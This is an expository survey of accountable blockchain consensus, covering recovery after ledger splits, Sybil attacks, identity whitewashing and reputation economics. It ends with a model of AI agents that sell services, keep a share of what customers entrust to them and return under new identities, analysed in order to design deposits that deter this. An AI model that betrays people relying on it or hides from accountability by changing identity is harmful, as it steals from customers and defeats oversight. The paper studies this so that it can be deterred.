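Some blockchains let participants come and go without notice. Bitcoin has kept running while the computing power behind it varied by many orders of magnitude, but PBFT and similar protocols stop when more than a third of their participants are offline. Neu, Tas and Tse (2021) proved in *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* that no protocol can both keep running with an unknown number of participants offline and guarantee to identify culprits after a disagreement. This holds even if messages always arrive on time, and even if the protocol only has to identify one culprit.

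Take the four participants again. If only A and B are online, the protocol must let them continue, and they confirm payment X. If only C and D are online, they must likewise be able to confirm a conflicting payment, Y. Now suppose all four are online, but one pair is faulty and behaves as though the other pair were absent:

| | If C and D are faulty | If A and B are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Hear nothing from C and D, and confirm X | Ignore C and D, and confirm X |
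| C and D | Ignore A and B, and confirm Y | Hear nothing from A and B, and confirm Y |
| Records an investigator receives | X signed by A and B; Y signed by C and D | X signed by A and B; Y signed by C and D |

An investigator would have to name C or D in the first case and A or B in the second, but the records are identical and nobody has signed both payments. A quorum of three would have forced someone to sign both, but it would also have stopped the group whenever two members were offline.

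### An accountable ledger inside an available one

Neu, Tas and Tse solve this by keeping two ledgers. An ordinary longest-chain protocol produces the full ledger, which keeps growing no matter who is online. A second layer, the accountability gadget, periodically marks a block as a checkpoint. Everything up to the latest checkpoint forms the accountable ledger, which is always a prefix of the full one.

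To create a checkpoint, a randomly chosen leader proposes a block that is already several blocks deep in the chain. Participants sign votes to accept or reject it, and an accountable consensus protocol orders these votes so that everyone counts the same ones. The block becomes a checkpoint when two-thirds of all participants, including those offline, have accepted it. If a third reject it, the group tries again with a new leader. After each new checkpoint, participants extend only chains that contain it.

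When two checkpoints conflict, at least a third of the participants can be identified as culprits. Either that many voted to accept both checkpoints, which the rules forbid, or the consensus protocol that orders the votes has split and produces proofs against those responsible. The gadget therefore needs a consensus protocol with good forensic support, such as a suitable variant of HotStuff.

| | Full ledger | Accountable ledger |
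|---|---|---|
| If many participants are offline | Keeps growing | Stops until more than two-thirds of the group are online and correct |
| If the network splits | May later lose entries | Stops, then catches up |
| Guarantee against faults | Safe and live while fewer than half of those online are faulty and messages arrive on time | Conflicting versions expose at least a third of the group |

Clients choose which ledger to trust. A coffee shop may accept the full ledger because it would rather lose an occasional payment than stop serving customers, while a car dealer may prefer to wait for a checkpoint before handing over a car.

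A test of the design ran 4,100 participants on machines in ten regions. When a quarter of the participants attacked, the full ledger kept growing, but more slowly, and checkpoints were only slightly delayed. Each participant used an average of 78 kilobytes per second of bandwidth.

*Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) adds a final vote that participants must never contradict, and lets each client decide how many of these votes it requires. Each client therefore makes for itself the trade-off involved in choosing a quorum size. A client that waits for votes from 80% of participants is protected against disagreement with equally cautious clients as long as fewer than 60% of participants are faulty, but just over 20% can block it by staying silent.

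None of these choices shows who caused a stall. If 40% of participants stop voting on checkpoints, the accountable ledger stops growing, and clients cannot tell whether the cause is an attack or a power cut.

### Penalties without proof

Ethereum deals with this problem by penalising absent participants, whatever the reason for their absence. When too few participants vote to finalise checkpoints, a mechanism called the inactivity leak gradually reduces the deposits of those who don't vote. The voters' share of the total deposits then rises until it reaches the two-thirds needed to finalise them.

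If participants with 60% of the deposits are voting, the absent 40% must lose a quarter of their deposits before the voters hold two-thirds of what remains, even though the absent participants may have done nothing wrong. A week after the Holesky split, a leak would have had to take about 44% of the absent participants' deposits to restore finality.

The leak can even undo the accountability of Casper's voting rules. Suppose a long network failure divides correct participants into two equal halves. Each half sees the other as absent and reduces the other's deposits on its own copy of the ledger. Once those deposits have fallen by half, each side holds two-thirds of what remains on its copy and can finalise its own checkpoints. The two ledgers then conflict, although nobody has broken a voting rule. Buterin and Griffith acknowledged this possibility when they proposed the leak. Lewis-Pye and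 Roughgarden call the leak a heuristic because it has no formal specification and its guarantees are unclear.

Many Tendermint chains also penalise participants for absence without requiring proof. In the Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building such chains, a participant whose votes appear in too few recent blocks is suspended and can lose part of its deposit. But the next block's proposer chooses which votes to record, as long as they make up more than two-thirds of the voting power. It can leave out a correct participant's vote, and no later proposer can add it. Hostile proposers could therefore make a participant look absent when it has voted every time, although the victim can retaliate when its turn to propose comes.

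Babylon, another design that Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe, makes silence easier to verify. When a chain stalls, its participants must publish their next votes on a separate blockchain that Bitcoin's miners maintain. Any participant whose vote does not appear there within a grace period loses its deposit. This prevents a proposer from hiding votes, but a correct participant that cannot reach the second blockchain in time still looks guilty. Babylon's guarantees therefore require a network with a known limit on delay.

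## Removing the culprits and repairing a split history

When A and B compare certificates in the four-participant example, they can prove that C and D signed both payments. But A's copy of the ledger still contains X, B's copy still contains Y, and C and D still have votes. Before the group can continue, A and B must agree on whom to remove and which history to keep.

Agreeing on whom to remove looks circular. The group needs consensus to change its membership, but consensus has just failed because too many members are faulty. Correct participants may also have different lists of culprits, as in the earlier group of seven. If so, they would count votes from different sets of members and might split again.

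The proofs do not determine which history to keep either, because X and Y both have valid certificates. The group could return to the last entry that everyone shares, but Gong and colleagues object that this throws away all the progress made since the split. After a long outage, the group could lose days of payments.

Published designs differ mainly in what they do with the two branches. ZLB keeps both, and a recoverable version of HotStuff keeps one. A third design rolls back to a point old enough for every correct participant to have accepted it.

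### ZLB: replacing the culprits

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2023), in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*, start from the incentives of blockchain participants, who earn rewards while they are online and could steal far more by spending coins twice. They expect more attacks on safety than on liveness, and therefore divide faulty participants into three classes:

- **Deceitful** participants send conflicting messages to cause a disagreement, but otherwise follow the protocol.
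- **Benign** participants never send conflicting messages, but may crash or send useless ones.
- **Byzantine** participants may do anything, including both of these.

Consensus among n participants under partial synchrony is possible only if n > 3t + d + 2q, where t, d and q are the numbers of Byzantine, deceitful and benign participants. The group must be able to decide while Byzantine and benign participants are silent, so the quorum size h can be at most n − t − q. Two quorums share at least 2h − n members, and this overlap must exceed t + d to prevent conflicting decisions. Combining these two conditions gives the bound. With 100 participants and quorums of 67, a protocol can tolerate 33 Byzantine participants, or 33 deceitful and 33 benign ones at the same time.

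Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's consensus protocol, Basilic, reaches this bound. Other accountable protocols fall short because deceitful participants can stall them by sending votes for X to some participants and votes for Y to others, so that neither value gains a quorum. In Basilic, participants who have waited too long exchange the signed votes they received. The conflicting votes expose their senders, and everyone then ignores those senders and lowers the quorum by one for each. *ZLB* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the design, had to assume instead that deceitful participants would behave honestly once their attacks had failed often enough.

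ZLB runs Basilic for each block, with a quorum of two-thirds. Four further steps deal with coalitions large enough to cause a disagreement anyway:

1. **Confirmation.** After deciding, a participant keeps collecting certificates from the others. In a group of 90, it must hear from 80 to be sure that a coalition of 49 has not split the group. It may never hear from that many, so the group continues with later blocks in the meantime.
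2. **Exclusion.** A participant that holds proofs against a third of the group stops deciding blocks, deletes those culprits from its own list and joins a vote on whom to exclude. Each participant proposes the proofs it holds, and the result combines many proposals.
3. **Inclusion.** A second vote admits one replacement for each excluded participant.
4. **Reconciliation.** Participants merge the blocks from the conflicting branches.

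Ignoring the proven culprits before the exclusion vote removes the circularity. Suppose 49 of 90 participants are deceitful. Once each correct participant ignores 30 proven culprits, 60 participants remain, of whom 19 are deceitful. That is less than a third, so consensus works again. If 50 were deceitful, 20 of the remaining 60 would be, which is exactly a third and therefore too many. ZLB thus requires that fewer than five-ninths of the group be deceitful.

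A smaller quorum in the exclusion vote raises the limit to two-thirds, but participants may then temporarily disagree about whom they have excluded. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli argue that this second disagreement hurts the attackers, who have to expose more of their members to cause it.

A participant that has not yet heard about the exclusion may also keep deciding blocks with the old group. With the quorum that gives the five-ninths limit, participants can be sure this has stopped only if fewer than four-ninths of the group were deceitful. Otherwise, they know that the disagreements will end, but not when.

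Replacements come from a pool that ZLB assumes contains at least 2n/3 honest candidates. ZLB also assumes that nobody enters the group twice during the same attack, which requires some way to recognise a culprit who returns under a new name. Even if every replacement is deceitful, the deceitful share of the group does not grow, because each one replaces a proven culprit. The pool eventually runs out of deceitful candidates, and later exclusions then reduce that share.

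### Paying for both branches

Suppose Alice has $1 million and, with the help of a deceitful coalition, pays it to Bob on one branch and to Carol on another. ZLB keeps both payments. Alice's money covers one, and the excluded participants' deposits cover the other. In the four-participant example, ZLB would keep both X and Y, and C and D would pay for the second use of the coin.

This works only if the deposits are large enough and the system holds them for long enough. Let G be the largest amount that one block can transfer and bG the coalition's total deposit. Let a be the number of branches the coalition can create, ρ the chance that its attack succeeds on any one block, and w the number of blocks before the system returns a deposit. On average, the deposits cover the losses if

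(1 − ρ^(w+1)) b ≥ (a − 1) ρ^(w+1)

The left side is the average amount that attackers forfeit when their attack fails before the deposit period ends. The right side is the average amount they gain when the attack outlasts that period. Both are in units of G.

A coalition of half the group can create three branches. If its deposit is a tenth of G and each attack has a 55% chance of success, w must be at least 4.1, so the wait is five blocks (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli round down to four). At a 90% chance, w must be 28. The number of possible branches grows steeply as the coalition approaches two-thirds of the group. For a coalition of 66% with the same 90% chance, w rises to 58.

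"Zero-loss" therefore means zero loss on average. In the three-branch example, one successful attack can take up to 2G, which is 20 times the deposit, so the system must already have collected enough from failed attacks to cover the loss.

The condition also requires ρ to be less than 1. Under partial synchrony, attackers may be able to keep honest participants divided on every block until the attackers are identified, which would make any waiting period too short. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli therefore assume that attackers cannot communicate arbitrarily faster than the honest participants they are trying to separate. ZLB can exclude culprits without this assumption, but cannot guarantee that their deposits will cover the damage.

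In a test on 90 machines in North America and Europe, none of them faulty, ZLB processed 16,626 transactions per second, 5.6 times as many as HotStuff. ZLB is faster largely because it combines many participants' proposals in each decision, whereas HotStuff decides one proposal at a time.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also simulated attacks by just under five-ninths of the group. When they imitated ordinary internet delays, attackers who voted both ways caused almost no disagreements. Larger groups were harder to split because the attackers took longer to coordinate, which gave honest participants more time to catch them. With a delay of 10 seconds between the honest parts of a group of 100, the same attack produced up to 52 conflicting proposals.

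When communication was slow, excluding the culprits took 57 seconds and admitting replacements took 21. Merging two blocks of 10,000 transactions took 41 milliseconds, even when every transaction conflicted. Nearly all of the repair time therefore went into agreeing on the membership.

### Recoverable HotStuff: recording removals in the chain

Gong and colleagues need neither a separate vote on whom to exclude nor a pool of replacements. When their version of HotStuff splits, it recovers as follows:

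1. A participant that learns of a conflicting branch downloads it, doubling the number of blocks it requests each time until it finds one that both branches share.
2. It chooses a branch by a fixed rule. For example, it may prefer the branch whose first differing block comes from the earlier round, and break ties by choosing the block with the smaller hash.
3. The leader of the chosen branch proposes a block that names the culprits and contains the proofs. Correct participants vote for it only if the branch now names at least t + 1 new culprits, or all those they know to have caused the split.
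4. Participants on that branch ignore the culprits from then on.

Under the rule, all correct participants choose the same branch once they have seen the same candidates, so they do not need to vote. The chain includes the list of culprits, so participants who agree on the chain also agree on the membership. A participant who still follows another branch continues to count the culprits' votes until switching branches.

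In the four-participant example, X and Y come from the same round, so the one with the smaller hash is kept. If that is X, B discards Y, and a merchant who relied on Y loses the payment even though B did nothing wrong.

#### Strong commit

To protect such merchants, Gong and colleagues add a stricter kind of decision called a strong commit. Each vote carries a marker giving the greatest height at which the voter has supported a conflicting block. If a participant votes for a block at height 5 and then switches to another branch, its later votes carry the marker 5, so they count as support for the new branch's blocks from height 6 onwards but not for the earlier ones.

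A block's endorsers are the participants whose votes count towards it. A correct participant endorses at most one block at each height. A strong commit requires enough endorsers that no conflicting block could gain as many.

In a group of seven with t = 2, a strong commit that protects against four faulty members needs all seven endorsers, by Gong and colleagues' formula. If the group then removes three culprits, at most one of the remaining four is faulty, and three endorsers are enough.

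When a strong commit requires every member, any one of them can block it by staying silent. Gong and colleagues therefore assume that any faulty participants beyond the usual third attack only safety. They consider this realistic for financial systems, where attackers can collect fees and double-spend coins only while the system is running. They also argue that users would rather wait than risk their money. For attackers who want to shut the system down, which the assumption does not cover, they rely on communication outside the protocol. Even with the assumption, faulty participants must make up less than two-thirds of the group.

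They measured the cost of these additions on machines in five regions, without any faults:

| | 7 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Unchanged | −4.3% |
| Latency | +12.87% | +8.85% |

A further test used a group of 19 with 12 faulty participants, who split the ledger twice. After the second recovery, they could not split it again. For two of the correct participants, average latency fell from between 7 and 8 seconds to about 0.77 seconds. Much of this improvement came from the end of the simulated outage, during which correct participants had kept waiting for leaders whose messages did not reach them. The group confirmed no new transactions during each recovery.

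### A recovery procedure that limits rollback

When recoverable HotStuff drops a branch, it can discard blocks of any age. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden limit this age with a recovery procedure that can be added to any protocol with suitable accountability. The procedure runs the protocol until a disagreement occurs, removes the culprits, and restarts the protocol with the remaining participants and a new starting log.

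The procedure uses two limits on message delay. The usual limit, Δ, may be seconds or less and determines how fast the group works in normal conditions. The second, Δ*, is much larger and should hold even during an attack, though operators may have to pass messages by other means to meet it. If delays exceed Δ*, the protocol keeps its ordinary guarantees as long as fewer than a third of the group misbehaves, but its recovery guarantees no longer hold.

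#### Strong finalisation

A participant finalises an entry as usual when it receives a certificate, but treats the entry as strongly final only after a further 2Δ* without learning of a conflict. In the first Δ*, the certificate reaches every other correct participant. Anyone who already knows of a conflict has the second Δ* to send back the evidence. If no evidence arrives, all correct participants have finalised the entry.

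If Δ* is one hour, for example, a customer might see a payment within seconds, but the merchant would have to wait two hours to be sure that recovery could not undo it.

#### Choosing the culprits and the new log

The group must remove the culprits without losing any entry that is strongly final for even one correct participant. The procedure works as follows:

1. A participant that discovers a disagreement stops the protocol and sends everyone a signed copy of its log, called a genesis message. It then waits 2Δ* to collect the others' logs.
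2. A randomly chosen leader lists all the culprits it can prove guilty and sets aside their genesis messages. It proposes the longest log that agrees with the logs of more than half of the remaining participants.
3. The others check the proofs and the calculation. They also check that the leader has included every genesis message they received in time from participants not on the list.
4. If more than half of the remaining participants vote for the proposal, their votes form a certificate. Each correct participant that receives the certificate locks on the proposal and waits another 2Δ*.
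5. If it finds no sign that the leader made two different proposals, it sends a finish vote. The group restarts once more than half of the remaining participants have done so.

Step 2 preserves every strongly final entry because all correct participants have it in their logs and make up more than half of the remaining participants. The wait in step 4 prevents two proposals from succeeding. By the time one correct participant sends a finish vote, all the other correct participants have received the same certificate and locked on the same proposal, so they will not support a different one later.

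The group gains a correct majority by removing the participants that the proofs expose. Suppose 59 of 90 participants are faulty. A disagreement in a protocol with the usual one-third threshold exposes at least 30 of them. Removing those 30 leaves 60 members, of whom 29 are faulty and 31 are correct. A correct majority is enough when message delays have a known limit, which Δ* provides, but it would not be enough under partial synchrony.

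If the first leader is correct, recovery takes at most 10Δ*, and each faulty leader before the first correct one adds 8Δ*. With 59 faulty participants out of 90, the group needs fewer than three leaders on average, but with a Δ* of one hour it could still be out of action for a day. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that the procedure works but do not report an implementation, so its performance in practice is less clear than that of the other two designs.

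### How often 90 participants can disagree

The group removes some of the attackers after each disagreement, so they can cause only a limited number of disagreements. In a group of 90, fewer than 30 faulty participants cannot cause any. If there are at least 30, they can cause one, but the group then removes at least 30 of them.

The attackers need a third of the remaining 60 participants, or 20 more, to cause a second disagreement, so they must have started with at least 50, five-ninths of the original group. The second recovery removes at least 20 more culprits and leaves a group of 40. If 59 participants were faulty at the start, at most nine of these 40 are faulty, which is well below a third.

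| Faulty participants at the start | Largest possible number of disagreements |
|---|---|
| 0–29 | 0 |
| 30–49 | 1 |
| 50–59 | 2 |
| 60 or more | No guarantee |

The guarantee ends at 60 faulty participants because the first recovery might then leave 30 faulty and 30 correct participants, with no correct majority to agree on a new log. Let x be the share of the original group that earlier recoveries have removed. The next disagreement requires faulty participants to make up at least x + (1 − x)/3 of the original group. Starting from x = 0, this gives one-third for the first disagreement and five-ninths for the second. The third value would be 19/27, or about 70%, but the guarantee ends at two-thirds because recovery needs a correct majority.

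Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that no design can improve on these limits without weakening liveness. Above two-thirds, a protocol cannot both limit rollback and guarantee a fixed number of disagreements for groups of every size, even if message delays have a known maximum.

### Why some history always stays at risk

Suppose a designer promises that the group will never undo an entry more than a day old. If the outage in the four-participant example lasts two days, A still finalises X within seconds, and B finalises Y. When the connection returns, both entries have been final for almost two days, but a single log can have only one of them as its first entry.

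Rollback cannot be limited unless message delays are also limited, because an outage can outlast any promised period. The proof adapts Dwork and colleagues' construction for the one-third bound and applies whenever the number of faulty participants may exceed the ordinary threshold.

By the same argument, when the delay limit is Δ*, an entry may still be undone after almost Δ*. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's procedure limits rollback to 2Δ*, and they leave open whether a better design could reduce this to Δ*.

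All three designs face this problem. ZLB preserves both payments, but it relies on an assumption about delays to ensure that the deposits cover them. Gong and colleagues make no such assumption, so an ordinary decision may be undone no matter how old it is. Their strong commit protects a user who waits for more votes rather than more time, but this requires the faulty participants to keep voting.

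### BlueBottle: a second group for repairs

In *BlueBottle*, a core group makes everyday decisions quickly but tolerates faults in only a fifth of its members. A larger group of guards, which includes the core members, handles repairs. It works more slowly and relies on a known limit on delay and an honest majority.

The guards compare the core group's output and look for conflicting signed blocks. If they find any, each core member that detects the fault commits to one list of culprits and broadcasts it with the evidence. The others sign the list if they accept it. The first valid list to complete this process is binding, and it contains more than a fifth of the core group. The guards can also exclude core members for silence, because message delay has a known limit and they can tell when a message is overdue.

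Checkpoints determine which history survives a split. Each honest core member may propose only one checkpoint at each height, even if it later sees a competing branch. A checkpoint needs signatures from four-fifths of the core group, so at least three-fifths of the group would have to sign both of two conflicting checkpoints. As long as fewer than three-fifths sign conflicting messages, only one checkpoint can succeed at each height, and the group follows it.

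The core group must hold about five-sixths of all deposits. An attacker with just under half of all deposits could place them all in the core group and hold just under 60% of that group's deposits.

In BlueBottle, clients can accept a transaction after two message delays or wait four for a checkpoint. If the core group splits, clients who accepted early may lose transactions. In tests, an implementation of the core protocol had 20–25% less latency than the protocol it builds on.

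### Effects that a ledger cannot undo

The three main designs treat the conflicting payments in the four-participant example differently:

| Design | What happens to X and Y | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ZLB | Both stand | C and D, if their deposits are large enough |
| Recoverable HotStuff | The branch rule keeps one | Whoever relied on the other |
| Recovery procedure with Δ* | The restarted log contains neither, and the group processes both again but can accept only one | Whoever relied on the other |

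Suppose X paid one merchant for a laptop, Y paid another for a camera, and both merchants have shipped the goods. Under either design that uses rollback, one merchant loses both the goods and the money, even though the correct participants followed the protocol. Proving that C and D misbehaved does not recover the goods. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli cite the shipping of goods as a reason not to base ZLB on an earlier protocol that rolls back wrongly ordered transactions.

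Merging solves this problem because coins are interchangeable. ZLB can pay the second merchant with a different coin, so the merchant loses nothing.

If the two branches sell the same unique item to different buyers, the merged ledger cannot keep both sales, so ZLB takes the item back from one buyer and pays compensation that the parties agreed on in advance. The same problem arises with programs on a blockchain, since a user may already have acted on a result that the merged ledger reverses. Deposits help only if money is an acceptable substitute for what the user lost.

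Some decisions trigger actions outside the system. If one branch contains an order to delete some files and the other an order to keep them, a computer that follows the first branch deletes the files. Rolling back the ledger removes the order but does not restore the files, and merging the branches leaves two contradictory orders.

The only reliable protection is to delay the action until recovery can no longer reverse the decision. In Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's design, that means waiting for strong finalisation, and in Gong and colleagues' design, for a strong commit. Waiting gives up some of the speed that made the protocol attractive, so a sensible operator would act at once on decisions that are easy to reverse and wait only for the others. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's procedure supports this to some extent, because each participant can choose its own delay limit, up to Δ*. That participant's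 strongly final entries are then safe as long as messages arrive within the limit it chose.

### Repair by administrators

Some earlier work assumes that an administrator will remove the culprits and restart the system. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden object that the administrator's decisions can move large sums of money, and that during an attack there may be nobody whose decisions all participants would accept. An administrator who can rewrite the ledger is also a single point of failure, which the participants adopted consensus to avoid.

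The objection is strongest for public blockchains, whose participants may have no common authority, and weaker for a group of banks or public agencies with a contract that a court can enforce. Such a group could use signed proofs to establish who caused the split and let administrators decide who compensates whom.

Whether automatic recovery works also depends on what caused the disagreement. Each of these designs removes participants who signed conflicting messages, whatever their reason for signing. The split on the Holesky test network came from a configuration error rather than an attack. A rule that follows the majority would have kept the invalid block if most participants had accepted it. Removing everyone who signed for both branches could have expelled operators who were trying to repair the damage. People had to decide which branch was valid, because the signatures showed only who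 had supported each one.

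## Cheap identities and returning under a new name

Once A and B have proved that C and D signed both payments, they can remove C and D from the group. But the proof identifies only two public keys. Generating a new key takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, so whoever controlled C and D can apply to join again as E and F. No signature connects the new keys to the old ones. ZLB assumes that nobody enters the group twice during the same attack, but the group cannot enforce this with keys alone.

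Whitewashing means abandoning a discredited identity and returning under a new one, which lets a participant escape the penalty for a fault that the group has already proved. In a Sybil attack, one party holds many identities at the same time. This defeats the fault threshold, because 34 of a group's 100 participants may be the same person.

### Why a group cannot count its own members

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), distinguishes entities, the actual machines or people, from identities, the names they present. His model favours the defenders, since every message arrives within a fixed time and nobody can block anyone else's messages. Even so, a participant can learn whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different entities only from a trusted authority, from other participants, or by testing the identities itself.

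To test strangers itself, a participant can set each of them a task that one computer could not do twice at once. For example, it can send every identity a different puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve and almost none to check. This test has two weaknesses:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ρ members. In a group of 100 that tolerates 33 faults, an attacker with 34 times the minimum resources can exceed the threshold alone.
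- The participant must test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle, free its computer and solve the next under another name, as often as it likes.

Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers does not help much. If the group admits anyone whom q members vouch for, attackers who already hold q identities can vouch for as many more as they want. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if the members run their tests at different times. If there are 60 correct members and q = 10, such an attacker can obtain six identities by approaching six separate sets of ten members in turn.

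Douceur concludes that if each faulty entity can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of faulty identities tolerates only a share φ/g of faulty entities. If each presents ten identities, a threshold of one-third falls to about one-thirtieth. Without an authority to vouch for identities, a large system can prevent this only under conditions that he considers unrealistic, such as members with nearly equal resources who all test each other simultaneously. This authority may be easy to overlook, as when a system recognises machines by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisations that allocate them.

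Open blockchains avoid counting identities. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) explains that these systems generally have to measure a participant's size by something scarce and costly, such as computing power or deposited currency. A party with 10% of the deposits has 10% of the votes whether it uses one key or a thousand. This protects the fault threshold but does not stop whitewashing, because a culprit who still has money can deposit it again under a new key.

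### What distrust of newcomers costs

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation can survive on auction sites, in online games and in support forums when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one player's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
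|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

After each period, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of new players joins. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier. But a player can take a new identifier at any time, and nobody can tell that player from a genuine newcomer.

If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation: everyone cheats a player who broke the rule in the previous period, and otherwise cooperates. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, so it is a net loss unless the player is likely to leave first. If players can change names freely, a cheater returns as a newcomer and escapes the punishment.

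Instead, the group could punish everyone by ending all cooperation as soon as anybody cheats. This works only if nobody makes a mistake. In a large group, someone will press the wrong key or lose a connection in almost every period, and some players may enjoy causing trouble.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers pay dues, meaning that they must cooperate with established players, who are sometimes allowed to cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave in each period. An established player who cheats another gains 1 but, if still in the game in the next period (a 90% chance), must start again as a newcomer. That player then has a 90% chance of meeting an established player, and can lose 2 by paying dues, and a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer, which loses the player the chance to collect dues worth 1. If established players always collected dues, the expected loss would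 be 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71. Collecting dues in about 58% of meetings with newcomers reduces the expected loss to 1, which is just enough to deter cheating.

Each time an established player collects dues, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. In a large group where mistakes are rare, the average payoff per period is therefore 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 in this example, compared with 1 under permanent names. If a fifth of the players leave in each period, the average falls to 0.89.

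Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Established players will keep their names only if they expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers, and the least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to them. This leaves honest newcomers worse off because they might be returning cheats, even if nobody cheats on purpose. Similar customs already existed online, where some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and traders of playing cards expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first.

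#### Entry fees and identifiers that nobody can replace

An entry fee makes the dues explicit and lets the group trust newcomers immediately, but the same fee deters wealthy players less than poor ones. Suppose money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players. Only a fee above 100 will then deter a wealthy player who gains 1 by cheating. A poor player who expects to stay for ten periods can earn only about 10 in total, so will not pay that much. A fee low enough to admit poor players would let wealthy ones keep cheating and returning under new names.

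Friedman and Resnick prefer to solve this with once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An issuer gives each person one pseudonym for a particular market or forum and never issues them a second. People can still take part under ordinary pseudonyms, but others will distrust them because they have chosen to keep the option of disappearing. The scheme restores full cooperation, except for mistakes, and excludes nobody for lack of money.

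The issuer must know who applies, but it need not know which pseudonym each person uses. Friedman and Resnick achieve this with blind signatures:

1. The applicant generates a new key pair and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The applicant sends the disguised key to the issuer in a request signed with the key for their real identity.
3. The issuer checks that this person has no identifier for this market yet, and signs the disguised key without learning what it is.
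4. The applicant removes the random factor, which leaves the new public key with a valid signature from the issuer.

The applicant should wait before using the pseudonym, because the issuer could otherwise match the next new name in the market to the latest request. Someone could obtain several identifiers by borrowing other people's real identities. The hardest choice is how widely one identifier should apply. Using one identifier for every auction on the internet prevents a cheat from starting again elsewhere, but it also lets anyone connect all of an honest person's purchases and sales. Limiting it to one kind of auction gives people more privacy but lets cheats move to another kind.

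### When betraying customers pays

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a cheater always gains the same amount. In a real market, an agent with a good reputation attracts more business, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this effect in a model of AI agents that sell services and can replace their identities.

An agent's reputation has a level, F, which is how well customers rate the agent, and a maturity, M, which is how much evidence supports the rating. Both are between 0 and 1, and together they determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent. In Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with excellent ratings from very few customers attracts little business.

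In each period, the agent has two options:

- **Honest work.** It earns a fee, f, on each unit of volume and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its future ratings.
- **Betrayal.** It keeps a share θ of everything customers have entrusted to it, pays a re-entry cost, κ_R, and starts again with a low reputation and a short record.

The agent values a payment in the next period at β times the same payment now, where β is less than 1. If reputations change very slowly, a unit of volume is worth f/(1 − β) in present and future fees to an honest agent, while betrayal yields θ immediately. If θ is larger than f/(1 − β), a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting, because it adds more to the gain from betrayal than to the value of honest work. If θ is smaller, a better reputation makes the agent more reluctant to betray anyone.

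#### A worked case

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and a volume of 0.01 for a new identity. In one set of tests, β = 0.9, so present and future fees are worth 0.6 per unit of volume. This is less than θ, so the temptation to betray rises with reputation. Under their formula for the limit in which reputations do not change, betrayal is profitable once volume exceeds 0.446.

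Two agents have the same rating, F = 0.9. One has a short record, M = 0.1, and attracts a volume of 0.3. The other has a long record, M = 0.9, and attracts a volume of 0.9. The table gives the total value of each choice with and without a stake, a deposit that the system confiscates after misconduct. Here the stake is a tenth of the agent's volume, and locking it up costs 3% of the stake per period.

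| | Short record (volume 0.3) | Long record (volume 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No stake: honest work | **0.180** | 0.540 |
| No stake: betrayal | 0.165 | **0.585** |
| With stake: honest work | **0.171** | **0.513** |
| With stake: betrayal | 0.135 | 0.495 |

Without a stake, only the agent with the longer record gains by betraying its customers. With the stake, neither agent gains, and the formula gives the same result for every reputation. Patience can also remove the incentive to betray. If β is 0.95, fees are worth 1.2 per unit, and betrayal is unprofitable at any volume even without a stake.

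The result also depends on the re-entry cost. If returning were free, the formula would favour betrayal in all four cases, even with a stake of this size, because the agent could keep stealing small amounts under one new name after another.

#### When a stake backfires

A stake reduces what the agent gains from betrayal, but it also makes honest work less profitable because the agent cannot use the money elsewhere. Let a be the cost per period of locking up one unit of money. If a is more than 1 − β, the cost of locking up the stake over time exceeds the stake itself, and increasing the stake makes betrayal more attractive relative to honest work for agents with enough business. In the worked case, a is 0.03 and 1 − β is 0.1, so a larger stake always reduces temptation.

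In the limit that Gatta and colleagues analyse, a larger stake does not make an honest agent dishonest, even when it raises the temptation to cheat. This holds as long as the stake costs the agent less than the fee, so that honest work stays profitable. They leave open what happens if the stake costs more than the agent earns in fees, but suggest that the stake could then become self-defeating.

They also find that a larger stake gives honest agents less reason to invest in quality, because additional business becomes less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. Paying interest on the stake, or accepting assets with few other uses, would reduce its cost.

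Under the model, proofs of guilt may be useful even when new names are easy to get. A culprit that only receives a bad rating keeps most of its long record and can recover. If others refuse to deal with its key at all, it has to rebuild that record from nothing under a new key. Starting again is harsher for any agent with a reputation worth having, and in Gatta and colleagues' computations it generally made betrayal worthwhile in fewer situations. A proof that anyone can check gives everyone a reason to refuse the key, but it does little against a new agent with no reputation to lose.

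These results come from chosen parameters, not estimates from a real market. The model also assumes that ratings reflect the quality of an agent's work, but agents with cheap identities can rate themselves.

### Registries for AI agents

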